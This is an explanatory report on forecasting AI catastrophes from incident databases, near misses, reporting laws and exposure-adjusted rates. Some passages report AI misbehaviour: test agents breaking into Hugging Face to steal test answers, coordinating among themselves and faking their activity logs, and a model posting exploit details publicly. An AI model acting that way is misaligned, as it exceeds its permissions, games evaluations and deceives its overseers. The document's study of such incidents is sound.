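# Forecasting rare AI catastrophes from a handful of past incidents and near misses

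## The forecasting problem and the terms it needs

AI incident forecasting uses records of past harm and near misses to estimate how often AI systems will cause harm and how severe it will be. The hardest events to forecast are catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, which no AI system has yet caused. Forecasters have only thousands of smaller incidents, which researchers and volunteers collect in public databases, and a few serious near misses, including the 2026 cases in which AI models broke into real companies' computer systems during security tests. The estimation methods come from older fields. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), forecasting the frequency of incidents is established practice in other safety-critical domains, while incident analysis of any kind is still at an early stage in AI.

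If a year passes with several serious AI near misses and no catastrophe, should the estimated chance of a catastrophe in the following year go up, go down or stay the same, and by how much? One reader will say the near misses show how close we came to disaster, while another will say that every one of them stopped short of it. We need some vocabulary to identify exactly where these readings of the same events differ.

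### The terms

Driving supplies an everyday example for each.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | An event in which an AI system caused, or allegedly caused, real harm | A driver scrapes a parked car |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because a safeguard, a limit or luck intervened | A car runs a red light and a crossing lorry brakes in time |
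| Precursor | An observed event that forms part of a known sequence of steps leading to a catastrophe | A coach leaks brake fluid, the first step towards brake failure on a mountain road |
| Catastrophe | Harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse; forecasters set the exact threshold differently | A fuel tanker explodes in a crowded tunnel |
| Exposure | The amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or years of deployment | A commuter drives 10,000 miles in a year |
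| Rate | The number of events divided by exposure | Two scrapes per 10,000 miles |
| Base rate | How often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, which serves as the starting probability for a new case | Of 1,000 new drivers, 60 crashed in their first year, so the next one starts at 6% |
| Prior | The probability a forecaster gives a claim before counting the new evidence | An insurer puts an applicant at 6% before looking at any driving history |
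| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is | Speeding fines are three times as common among drivers who go on to crash as among those who do not |

Writers define these terms differently. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harms and near misses, and note that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Merging the two makes forecasting harder, because a harm and an averted harm carry different information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, has this problem because its incident index adds together realised harms, misuse that companies blocked and allegations from lawsuits. A rise in such an index could reflect more harm, better blocking or more lawsuits.

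Near misses also differ in what stopped the harm. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports the work of risk analysts Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who describe near misses as outcomes that "could have been worse but for the intervention of good fortune". That description covers luck but leaves out safeguards. A safeguard that worked as designed will probably work again, which we can't assume of luck, so the two kinds of near miss deserve different weights.

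To identify an event as a precursor, someone has to know the sequence of events it belongs to. A single accident may not reveal that sequence. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, points out that investigators of one crash can struggle to tell a condition that led to it from a coincidence.

People comparing incident counts easily forget exposure, the amount of activity in which incidents could occur. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) illustrates this with two sectors of airspace. In sector BLUE, aircraft spend 70% of their flight time climbing or descending, and 70% of incidents happen then. In sector RED, they spend only 10% of their time that way, but 50% of incidents happen then. Per hour, climbing or descending in RED therefore produces nine times as many incidents as level flight, while in BLUE the two rates are equal. Yet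 most workshop audiences, shown only the incident percentages, answer that BLUE has the bigger problem with vertical movement. Raw counts of AI incidents can mislead in the same way. If incidents double in a year in which use triples, the rate has fallen by a third.

### What a year of near misses does to an estimate

With these terms the problem of the year with near misses and no catastrophe has a definite form. The forecaster states two rival hypotheses, gives each a prior, and asks how probable the year's events were under each. Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining the two, is short in terms of odds (the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its rival):

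new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI deployment is either fragile, with a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, or robust, with a 0.1% chance. The forecaster gives fragile a 20% probability, or odds of 0.25. The overall annual probability of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 0.48%.

Now the year passes without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 98% if deployment is fragile and 99.9% if it is robust, so the likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.98. The estimate falls from 0.48% to 0.47%. One quiet year provides almost no evidence because it was the expected result either way.

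The near misses matter more, and they can push in any direction. If a cluster of serious near misses is three times as probable under fragile deployment as under robust, the probability of fragile rises to 42% and the estimate roughly doubles, to 0.91%. If the cluster is equally probable under both, the estimate stays at 0.47%. And if it is only half as probable under fragile deployment, perhaps because careful developers test hard and publish what they find while careless ones notice little, the estimate drops to 0.31%. (The sum simplifies by treating the near misses and the absence of catastrophe as separate evidence, although each near miss was also an occasion for the catastrophe to happen.)

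So the two readers of the record disagree about a likelihood ratio, and the incident count alone cannot resolve that disagreement. A forecast also depends on which hypotheses the forecaster considers. This forecaster considered none that put the risk above 2%, so no number of near misses could push the estimate higher.

### Why counting past cases is not available

Most risk forecasts need far less judgement than forecasts of AI catastrophe. A motor insurer counts crashes, divides by drivers or miles, and sets a price. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the same method would put the risk at zero, which almost nobody would accept. Industries that do have accidents face a milder version of this problem. Oster and Zorn (1989), in *Incident Data and Aviation Safety*, judged accident and fatality data poorly suited to detecting a change in airline safety quickly, because airline accidents had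 become rare and usually took several failures at once. Forecasters can't fill the gap by trial and error either, because the consequences of each error are unacceptable, as Tamuz observes of hazardous industries generally.

The exposure side of the fraction is also a problem. Ten years of records on one model of car describe more or less the same machine, but developers replace leading AI models within months, so ten years of AI deployment produce a series of short records on different systems. The oldest records are the least relevant to the next system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the lack of historical data on novel capabilities and failure modes as an immediate obstacle to quantifying AI risk.

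Past AI harms may also differ in kind from catastrophes. The harms that Wei and Heim cite include a $25.6 million financial scam and the accidental deletion of a company's code. A catastrophe might involve an engineered pathogen or a system that its operators can no longer control, and it is far from obvious that an incident like the code deletion helps estimate the chance of either. Minor and fatal car crashes share causes such as speed and inattention, which is partly why an insurer can learn about one from the other. Whether small and large AI harms share causes is unsettled, and the records often lack the detail to help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about the field's technical foundations, notes that historical data often show that an incident occurred but not which tools or capabilities the AI system displayed, and that dividing responsibility between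 the system and the humans involved is hard.

The workshop report still finds such data useful as a first input to a risk model and for backtesting, which means checking the model's predictions against past values. Both uses seem right for frequent harms. For catastrophe, backtesting can check the lower steps of a model but not the top one, because there are no past values to compare.

### Three different questions

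Discussions of AI incident data tend to conflate three questions: how many incidents will occur next year, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether a particular warning sign should trigger action. A good answer to one of these questions can be of no help in answering another.

The number of incidents is the easiest quantity to forecast, because there is plenty of data and the outcome is known within a year. A forecast of 400 incidents is excellent if 410 occur, but it gives no information about catastrophe unless somebody has shown that incident counts and catastrophe risk move together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the ratio of its incident index to its index of AI use declined over three annual data points, and warns that the decline gives no information about the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed.

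Reported near misses in US aviation fell from 1999 to 2001, while the number classed as "critical" rose. A US government table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, grades near collisions by whether chance or a pilot's action averted them, and calls them critical if it was chance. The total fell from 257 to 239 to 211, while critical cases rose from 28 to 30 to 37. Anyone using only the total to gauge danger would have missed that rise. However, random variation could explain a rise that small, and pilots' willingness to report affects both counts.

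Conversely, a sound estimate that catastrophe has a 0.5% chance next year does not help a regulator decide whether to hire enough staff for 400 incident reports or for 4,000.

Whether to act on a warning sign depends on the losses at stake and on what the action would achieve. Suppose pausing a deployment loses 1 unit of value, a catastrophe loses 1,000, and a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe. At a risk of 0.1%, the pause prevents an average loss of 0.5 units, which is less than the 1 unit it loses. If a warning sign raises the risk to 0.3%, the pause prevents an average loss of 1.5 units and becomes worthwhile. The odds against catastrophe are still better than 300 to 1 at that point, so waiting until a catastrophe is likely would mean acting too late. However, a forecaster who puts the annual risk at 2% may have good reason for standing precautions but no reason to react to a sign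 that appears as often in safe systems as in dangerous ones.

Action is sometimes justified even when nobody can answer the other two questions. Tamuz describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme managed by the US space agency NASA. Pilots report to it voluntarily, so a change in the number of reports is not a reliable sign of a change in safety. Yet its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent wake of Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. The analysts did not need a rate to see the problem, because pilots were getting into trouble even when they kept to the rule. The finding did not reach the right people at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, and corrective action came only after several accidents that investigators attributed to wake turbulence.

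### Three routes from the record to a forecast

Direct counting divides the number of past events by exposure and assumes the resulting rate will continue. Near-miss scoring estimates the probability that each near miss would have ended in catastrophe, given what had already gone wrong, and adds up these probabilities. Extrapolation fits a curve to the sizes of small and medium harms and extends it to sizes nobody has seen.

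None of these methods can work from the incident record alone. Where data are missing, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends expert elicitation and Monte Carlo simulation. In expert elicitation, specialists estimate the probability of each step under a formal protocol. Monte Carlo simulation replaces single guesses with ranges and runs the model many times. This shows how uncertain the answer is, given the inputs, but adds no new facts about the world.

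The idea behind scoring near misses predates concern about AI incidents. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn from events that almost never happen to them. One of the two strategies they review is to experience the rare event more richly. Flight Safety Foundation, which builds on their work, explains that this means treating an accident as a detailed story instead of a single data point. Investigators break the accident into many smaller events, and people with different expertise interpret each one. One AI intrusion would then yield several observations, such as which permission failed, what the model did next and how long the staff took to notice.

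The other strategy is to simulate experience by treating near misses and imagined outcomes as extra data. The reasoning is that what happened was one draw from a distribution of things that could have happened. A driver who falls asleep and wakes unhurt at the roadside has had no accident, but should still learn from how easily one could have happened. The Foundation concludes that real understanding requires considering the whole distribution, including the events that did not occur.

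The extra data are risky to rely on because they come partly from the person imagining them. March and colleagues say the methods they observed are "not guaranteed" to produce agreement, valid knowledge or better performance, or even to keep the organisation alive. People have used the same list of nuclear-weapons near misses as proof that the world was lucky and as proof that the defences were sound. People also tend to favour the more reassuring interpretation. In an experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, participants rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, near miss or failure, and they tended to judge the near miss as a success. The paper argues that people who interpret a near miss this way feel safer and go on to make riskier choices.

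Prior beliefs also affect how forecasters interpret a near miss. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* names the content and strength of prior beliefs as the most important influence on how people react to such events. A forecaster who already thinks deployment is fragile reads the near miss as a sign of fragility and chooses a high likelihood ratio to match, which in Bayesian terms counts the prior twice. Agreement among forecasters would not fix this, because an industry can settle on a stable, shared account of a near miss that predicts nothing. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* distinguishes a lesson's validity, meaning its use for understanding, prediction and control, from its reliability, meaning the degree to which people share it and keep to it, and holds that learners must trade one against the other. Forecasters can partly guard against double counting by writing down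 their likelihood ratios before the year begins, when they do not yet know which interpretation they will want.

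## Collecting incidents and near misses

Forecasters can only count recorded events. Three public collections hold much of what outsiders know about AI incidents, and a separate project classifies the entries in one of them. The largest collection has about ten times as many entries as the one researchers have classified most closely, partly because the two use different definitions.

### The public sources

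Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 because AI companies were repeating their failures and, unlike the aviation industry, had no systematic record of them, as he recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Near misses count, because the working definition in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. One of the paper's examples is a report of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The editors keep a separate list of "issues", dangers that have not yet produced an event.

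The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents from 5,300 reports in October 2025. Its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly list of new entries. The four roundups covering August 2025 to July 2026 list 101, 108, 109 and 148 new entries, or 466 in total. A later entry on the database's *Large language model developers* page is numbered 1783, so the database has continued to grow.

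These figures count entries by when they were added, not by when the events happened. Fewer than 60 of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 describe something dated to those months, and two describe events from January 2020. A chart of new entries per quarter therefore largely reflects the editors' work.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the much larger AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software gathers news articles, groups those about the same event, and sorts the events into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm is plausible. The OECD site listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, but another OECD count from the same week was 17,048, so the total is approximate.

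The hazards in the OECD's monitor include some events that are much less serious than near misses. One is the signing of a contract for AI mine detection. Nothing had gone wrong, but according to an AI-generated explanation on the OECD site, the signing counts as a hazard because the system might one day malfunction or be open to misuse. A count of near misses based on the monitor's hazards would therefore include ordinary business news.

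The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) accepts submissions from the public, and its operators filter them before publishing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. Near misses therefore qualify if they become public, but harms that build up slowly fit the definition poorly.

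The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its events from the AIID. It uses a large language model to label each incident, based on the AIID's reports, by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and the risk tier it would have under EU law. The tracker includes near misses because the AIID does.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the reliability of incident labels by having two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rate each for ten types of harm. Their severity ratings scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the reviewers' eventual consensus at least that closely, but the reviewers had agreed only weakly with each other. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk tiers. Rewritten instructions brought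 the best model up to the human level, but the team tested them on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so the gain may not carry over to new cases.

The weak agreement on severity matters most for catastrophe forecasting, which depends on telling serious events from minor ones. The MIT team also warns that language models' ratings tend to cluster in a narrow range, which would make the worst incidents look less severe than they were.

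### One break-in under several definitions

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. As Mission Local reports, AI agents (systems that act towards a goal without step-by-step supervision) exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other notes, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, and days later it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer data.

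The break-in was an incident because it happened to a real company. It was also a near miss, since agents with that access might have done far more damage. A source may include or leave out the break-in, depending on its definitions.

| Source or law | What it covers | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm | Yes, as Incident 1604 |
| MIT tracker | Incidents in the AIID | Yes, through the AIID |
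| OECD monitor | Incidents: harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Hazards: plausible harm | Yes, as an incident if the intrusion counts as harm to property or a breach of rights, and otherwise as a hazard |
| AIAAIC | Sudden public events that cause or could cause harm | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful |
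| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Three types of realised harm and one type of deception by a model | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | Probably not, for the same reasons |

If Hugging Face's defences had stopped the agents, the AIID and AIAAIC could still have recorded the attempt, and the OECD could have listed it as a hazard, but only if someone had made it public. The EU definition would clearly have excluded it, because no harm would have occurred. The main difficulty in collecting near misses is that the laws that can demand information mostly exclude them, so collectors have to rely largely on sources without that power.

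### Legal duties to report

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. The EU and American rules have changed since then.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers of "high-risk" systems 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. But the EU has postponed the rules for these systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 will probably produce few reports.

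A separate provision, Article 55, already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator. Under the 2026 amendments, the office will also supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). By late November, the European Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

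California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four types of incident require harm to have happened:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them
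- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model

The fourth type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This can happen before any harm occurs. Deception during an evaluation designed to draw it out does not count.

The Hugging Face break-in tested these rules within the law's first year. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The fourth type of incident comes closest to covering it. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the research nonprofit METR, and the evaluation was designed to measure hacking, which is arguably different from being designed to draw out deception. But the clause also requires a materially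 higher risk of catastrophe, so the state has plenty of room for judgement.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A year with no reports from California could therefore mean that nothing happened, that no incident met the reporting threshold, or that companies did not report.

New York enacted its RAISE Act in late 2025 and later amended it to adopt California's definition. An earlier version had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state (KPMG, 2026).

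Few of these reports will reach forecasters. California exempts them from its public-records law (statute text on Counsel Stack). The Office of Emergency Services instead writes an annual report that anonymizes and aggregates the incidents, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A forecaster might learn that four incidents occurred but not which safeguard failed in any of them. In the EU, reports go to the authorities. McGregor says neither jurisdiction yet has the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such data at scale.

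Several proposals would widen these duties. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) urged the state to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. A week later, the governor's office published recommendations that include more incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of these changes is law yet. In Congress, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June, would define the terms and create a path to federal reporting.

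### What the record leaves out

The AIID relies on public media reports, so the true number of incidents is probably higher, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out. The sample is also biased, because an event needs a victim who complains, a journalist who listens and a visible connection to AI to be reported. Even companies with full access to their own systems miss incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

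Which incidents the database includes also depends on the languages its editors search in. Atherton has been searching Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed. In the batch from May to July 2026, 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in the category for political influence operations. Other small countries probably have similar incidents that nobody has looked for, so these figures don't show that Kosovo is a world centre of AI election manipulation. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

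The record also covers dramatic events better than diffuse ones. A robotaxi driving into floodwater is easy to record because it has a date and a place, but a recommendation algorithm that slightly worsens millions of lives may harm each person too little for them to notice. Paeth and colleagues say the AIID includes harms to society as a whole, but that these are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Forecasters will find little relevant data on gradual catastrophes, such as a slow loss of human control over institutions.

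Editors must also decide when to count repeated failures as one incident. In the same batch, two scams that used AI images of missing dogs have separate entries, while a single entry covers all of the more than 8,000 users whom the chat platform Discord wrongly banned. The attack by 700 OpenAI agents also has one entry. The AIID has proposed cataloguing "variants", meaning incidents that involve the same system, causes and kind of harm as a known one. Until databases do this consistently, entry counts will understate how many times widely used systems fail, and the undercount will grow as more people use the same model.

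For catastrophe forecasting, the worst gap in the incident record is the near misses that developers keep private. Established high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, and US nuclear operators must report certain events by law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely adopted equivalent for AI. McGregor blames legal liability. A company that writes an honest account of how its system nearly hurt someone creates a document that opposing lawyers can obtain in court. That danger became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting. Wei and Heim note that companies also have little reason to report voluntarily to an agency that can fine them, and therefore suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies to account.

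Disclosure after the fact can leave gaps too. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the events behind the Hugging Face break-in, but restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, which anyone estimating how close the event came to something worse would need to know. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report of an earlier, undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents tied to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

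Unreported near misses can make the risk look larger as well as smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers had 100 near misses last year. The first safeguard stopped 90, and the last safeguard stopped the other 10, which were close calls. Close calls are harder to hide, so the public hears about 8 of them but only 1 of the other 90. Close calls then make up 89% of the 9 near misses on the public record, compared with 10% of all near misses. A forecaster who counts the public close calls gets 8, which is not far from the true 10. A forecaster who learns from an insider that there were 100 near misses, and applies the public 89% to them, estimates 89 close calls.

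### What the recorded incidents are about

Most of the record concerns people misusing AI against other people. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, under "malicious actors". Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents in that group. Another 22% of all incidents fell under safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems. In the current version, malicious actors are still the largest category, about half of all incidents are intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Only 2% of incidents happened before deployment.

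Little of this bears directly on catastrophe. A typical deepfake scam needs a criminal, a convincing video and a victim who transfers money, none of which is a step towards mass deaths. If such scams doubled, forecasters would learn something about how cheap deepfakes had become and how fast criminals adopt new tools. Knowing the speed of adoption has some value for forecasting misuse in general.

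The 2% figure is a bigger problem, because early signs of a dangerous model may well appear before release, when developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved at least one unreleased model. The low figure is weak evidence of safety because outsiders rarely see these tests, although it could also mean that little goes wrong before deployment.

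A forecaster interested in loss of control starts with only a handful of cases, even though the AIID has well over a thousand. Of the 148 entries in its latest batch, 11 fall under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Only two of those describe models getting past their limits during a developer's own tests: the Hugging Face break-in, and a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of an exploit to public websites. Other entries may matter for particular routes to catastrophe, including one on ransomware run by a language model.

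### Building a usable record

A forecaster can't fix the public databases, but can build a smaller record from them that suits the question.

1. **Fix the definition and the unit of counting before reading the entries.** One workable definition is "an AI system gained access to an outside computer system without permission", with one entry per campaign and separate fields for the number of agents and targets. A forecaster who chooses the definition afterwards will be tempted to fit it to whichever events have been in the news.

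2. **Search several sources, merge duplicates and save a dated copy.** Each entry needs the date of the event, the date it became public and who disclosed it. The saved copy matters because the AIID keeps adding incidents to past years, and MIT plans to relabel the whole database with a newer model. Otherwise, an apparent trend could come from a change in the data or the labels.

3. **For every near miss, log what stopped it.** The entry should say whether it was a safeguard, a limit on what the system could or tried to do, or luck, and which other safeguards remained. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's containment failed, and the agents' narrow goal of finding test answers may have limited the damage. That limit may not hold next time, because the next group of agents may have a different goal. Where nobody outside the company knows what stopped the harm, the entry should say "unknown".

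4. **Note common causes.** Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If poorly isolated test environments were behind several of these intrusions, they are repeated signs of one weakness, and treating them as independent events would overstate the evidence. A single repair could also prevent most of the repeats, so the old count would be a poor guide to the following year.

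## Turning incident counts into rates

Three things can change the number of incidents on record: how much harm each use of AI causes, how much people use AI, and how likely a harmful event is to reach the record. They multiply:

count = rate × exposure × reporting probability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hold 50 million chatbot conversations in a year, 20 in every million go badly wrong, and 1 in 10 of those is recorded in a database. That year would have 1,000 harmful conversations and 100 records.

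The following year the database has 200 records and use has tripled to 150 million conversations. The record count alone doesn't show whether harm per use rose or fell, because that depends on the reporting probability. If the probability stayed at 10%, there were 2,000 harmful conversations, or 13 per million, and harm per use fell by a third. If it doubled, there were 1,000, or 7 per million, and harm per use fell by two thirds. If journalists lost interest and it halved, there were 4,000, or 27 per million, and harm per use rose by a third.

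The reporting probability is a product of several probabilities. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six steps between an event and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, keep a record and disclose it, and then the database's maintainers have to find the report and accept the event as within scope. If 70% of the events that reach each step pass it, 12% end up in the database. If the pass rate is 80%, 26% do, so a modest improvement at every step would more than double the count even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

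The OECD's monitor can also count one event as several incidents, because it groups news articles within a rolling four-day window and coverage may resume a week later. According to the OECD site, incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by AI news partly corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it is a poor substitute for dividing by use, because coverage of a run of product launches would lower the share even if AI became no safer.

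### Comparing two years

Mengesha and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing two periods instead of estimating a rate for one. If a database catches 5% of harmful events in both years, the 5% cancels out, and the ratio of the counts equals the ratio of actual harmful events. This fails if reporting changes between the years.

The method begins with a monitoring question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe: "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" To write it, the analyst has to decide what counts as exposure before looking for data.

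The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available for each:

1. direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash filings
2. a combination of partial sources, such as a census and a survey
3. a plausible range from experts in the field
4. abstention, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

The harm recorded in an incident database is usually only a lower bound on the true figure. Turning it into a rate also requires an estimate of exposure, such as the amount of use, and confidence in the rate is limited by the weaker of the two estimates. It is useful to let analysts decline to give a rate, because they otherwise tend to treat missing data as an absence of harm.

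The two trends together give a category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst cannot establish one of the trends, or cannot distinguish it from no change because it is too small, the result is "unclassifiable". The categories give only the direction of each trend, not its size. Total harm can grow for years in a field classified as "mitigating" if use grows faster than harm per use falls.

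### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on conversations from 2024 and 2025 in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. After the team removed duplicates and general trend stories from the OECD entries, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. The AIID's lower bound rose from 2 conversations in 2024 to more than 10,000 in 2025 because two of its entries were trend stories.

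The team based its main estimate on figures from OpenAI, which reported that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied this share to its estimates of all weekly US chatbot users, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had also tested how often successive models responded badly to such conversations. From those tests, the team took a bad-response rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

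| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | Tripled |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up by a factor of 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

The category is therefore "mitigating", although total harm rose. To test how robust this classification was, the team ran simulations in which each harm estimate could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The category was "mitigating" in 58.6% of the simulations, "unclassifiable" in 31.6% and "escalating" in 9.8%.

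The evidence behind the table is narrower than it looks. The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure cancels out the user numbers and the 0.15%, leaving only OpenAI's test results, weighted by month. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace, which mattered more in 2025 because OpenAI's share of users was shrinking.

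Annual totals also hide changes within the year. The team's own inputs imply that about 31,000 conversations a week had a bad response in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025. Between those dates, the number rose far above both figures, then fell when the newer models arrived. Someone who saw only the annual totals would conclude that total harm was still rising at the end of 2025, although it had probably fallen by then.

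The method works less well for deliberate attacks, which matter more for catastrophe. Mengesha and colleagues had to leave cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassified because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure, the population that criminals could target rather than the people they did target.

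Rates of intrusion by AI agents during tests should in principle be easier to estimate, since developers know how long their agents ran and what they could reach, but outsiders mostly don't have this information. The number of users would be a bad substitute for it, because an agent working overnight with network access has far more chances to break into something than a chatbot answering a request for a recipe.

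### A test against compulsory reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where news-based incident records can be checked against better data. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these filings with 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents that the AIID had gathered from 565 reports, mostly news articles, between July 2014 and February 2025.

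The news-based record had no incidents in 73 of the 128 months (57%). The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but the curve the team fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for much of the average. The latest months therefore always look quieter than they were, and forecasters cannot correct their counts precisely.

The team borrowed its approach from epidemiology, sorting each month into one of six phases by the level of incidents and their recent trend. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". If the AIID reflected what was happening on the roads, the rules should have put most months in the same phase whichever record the team used.

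They agreed in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%. Some agreement would occur by luck, and given how often each phase appeared in each record, luck alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance was achieved:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of the failure came from the 54% of the 85 months in which the AIID had no incidents. The phases could not match in those months because California had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, they matched only 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

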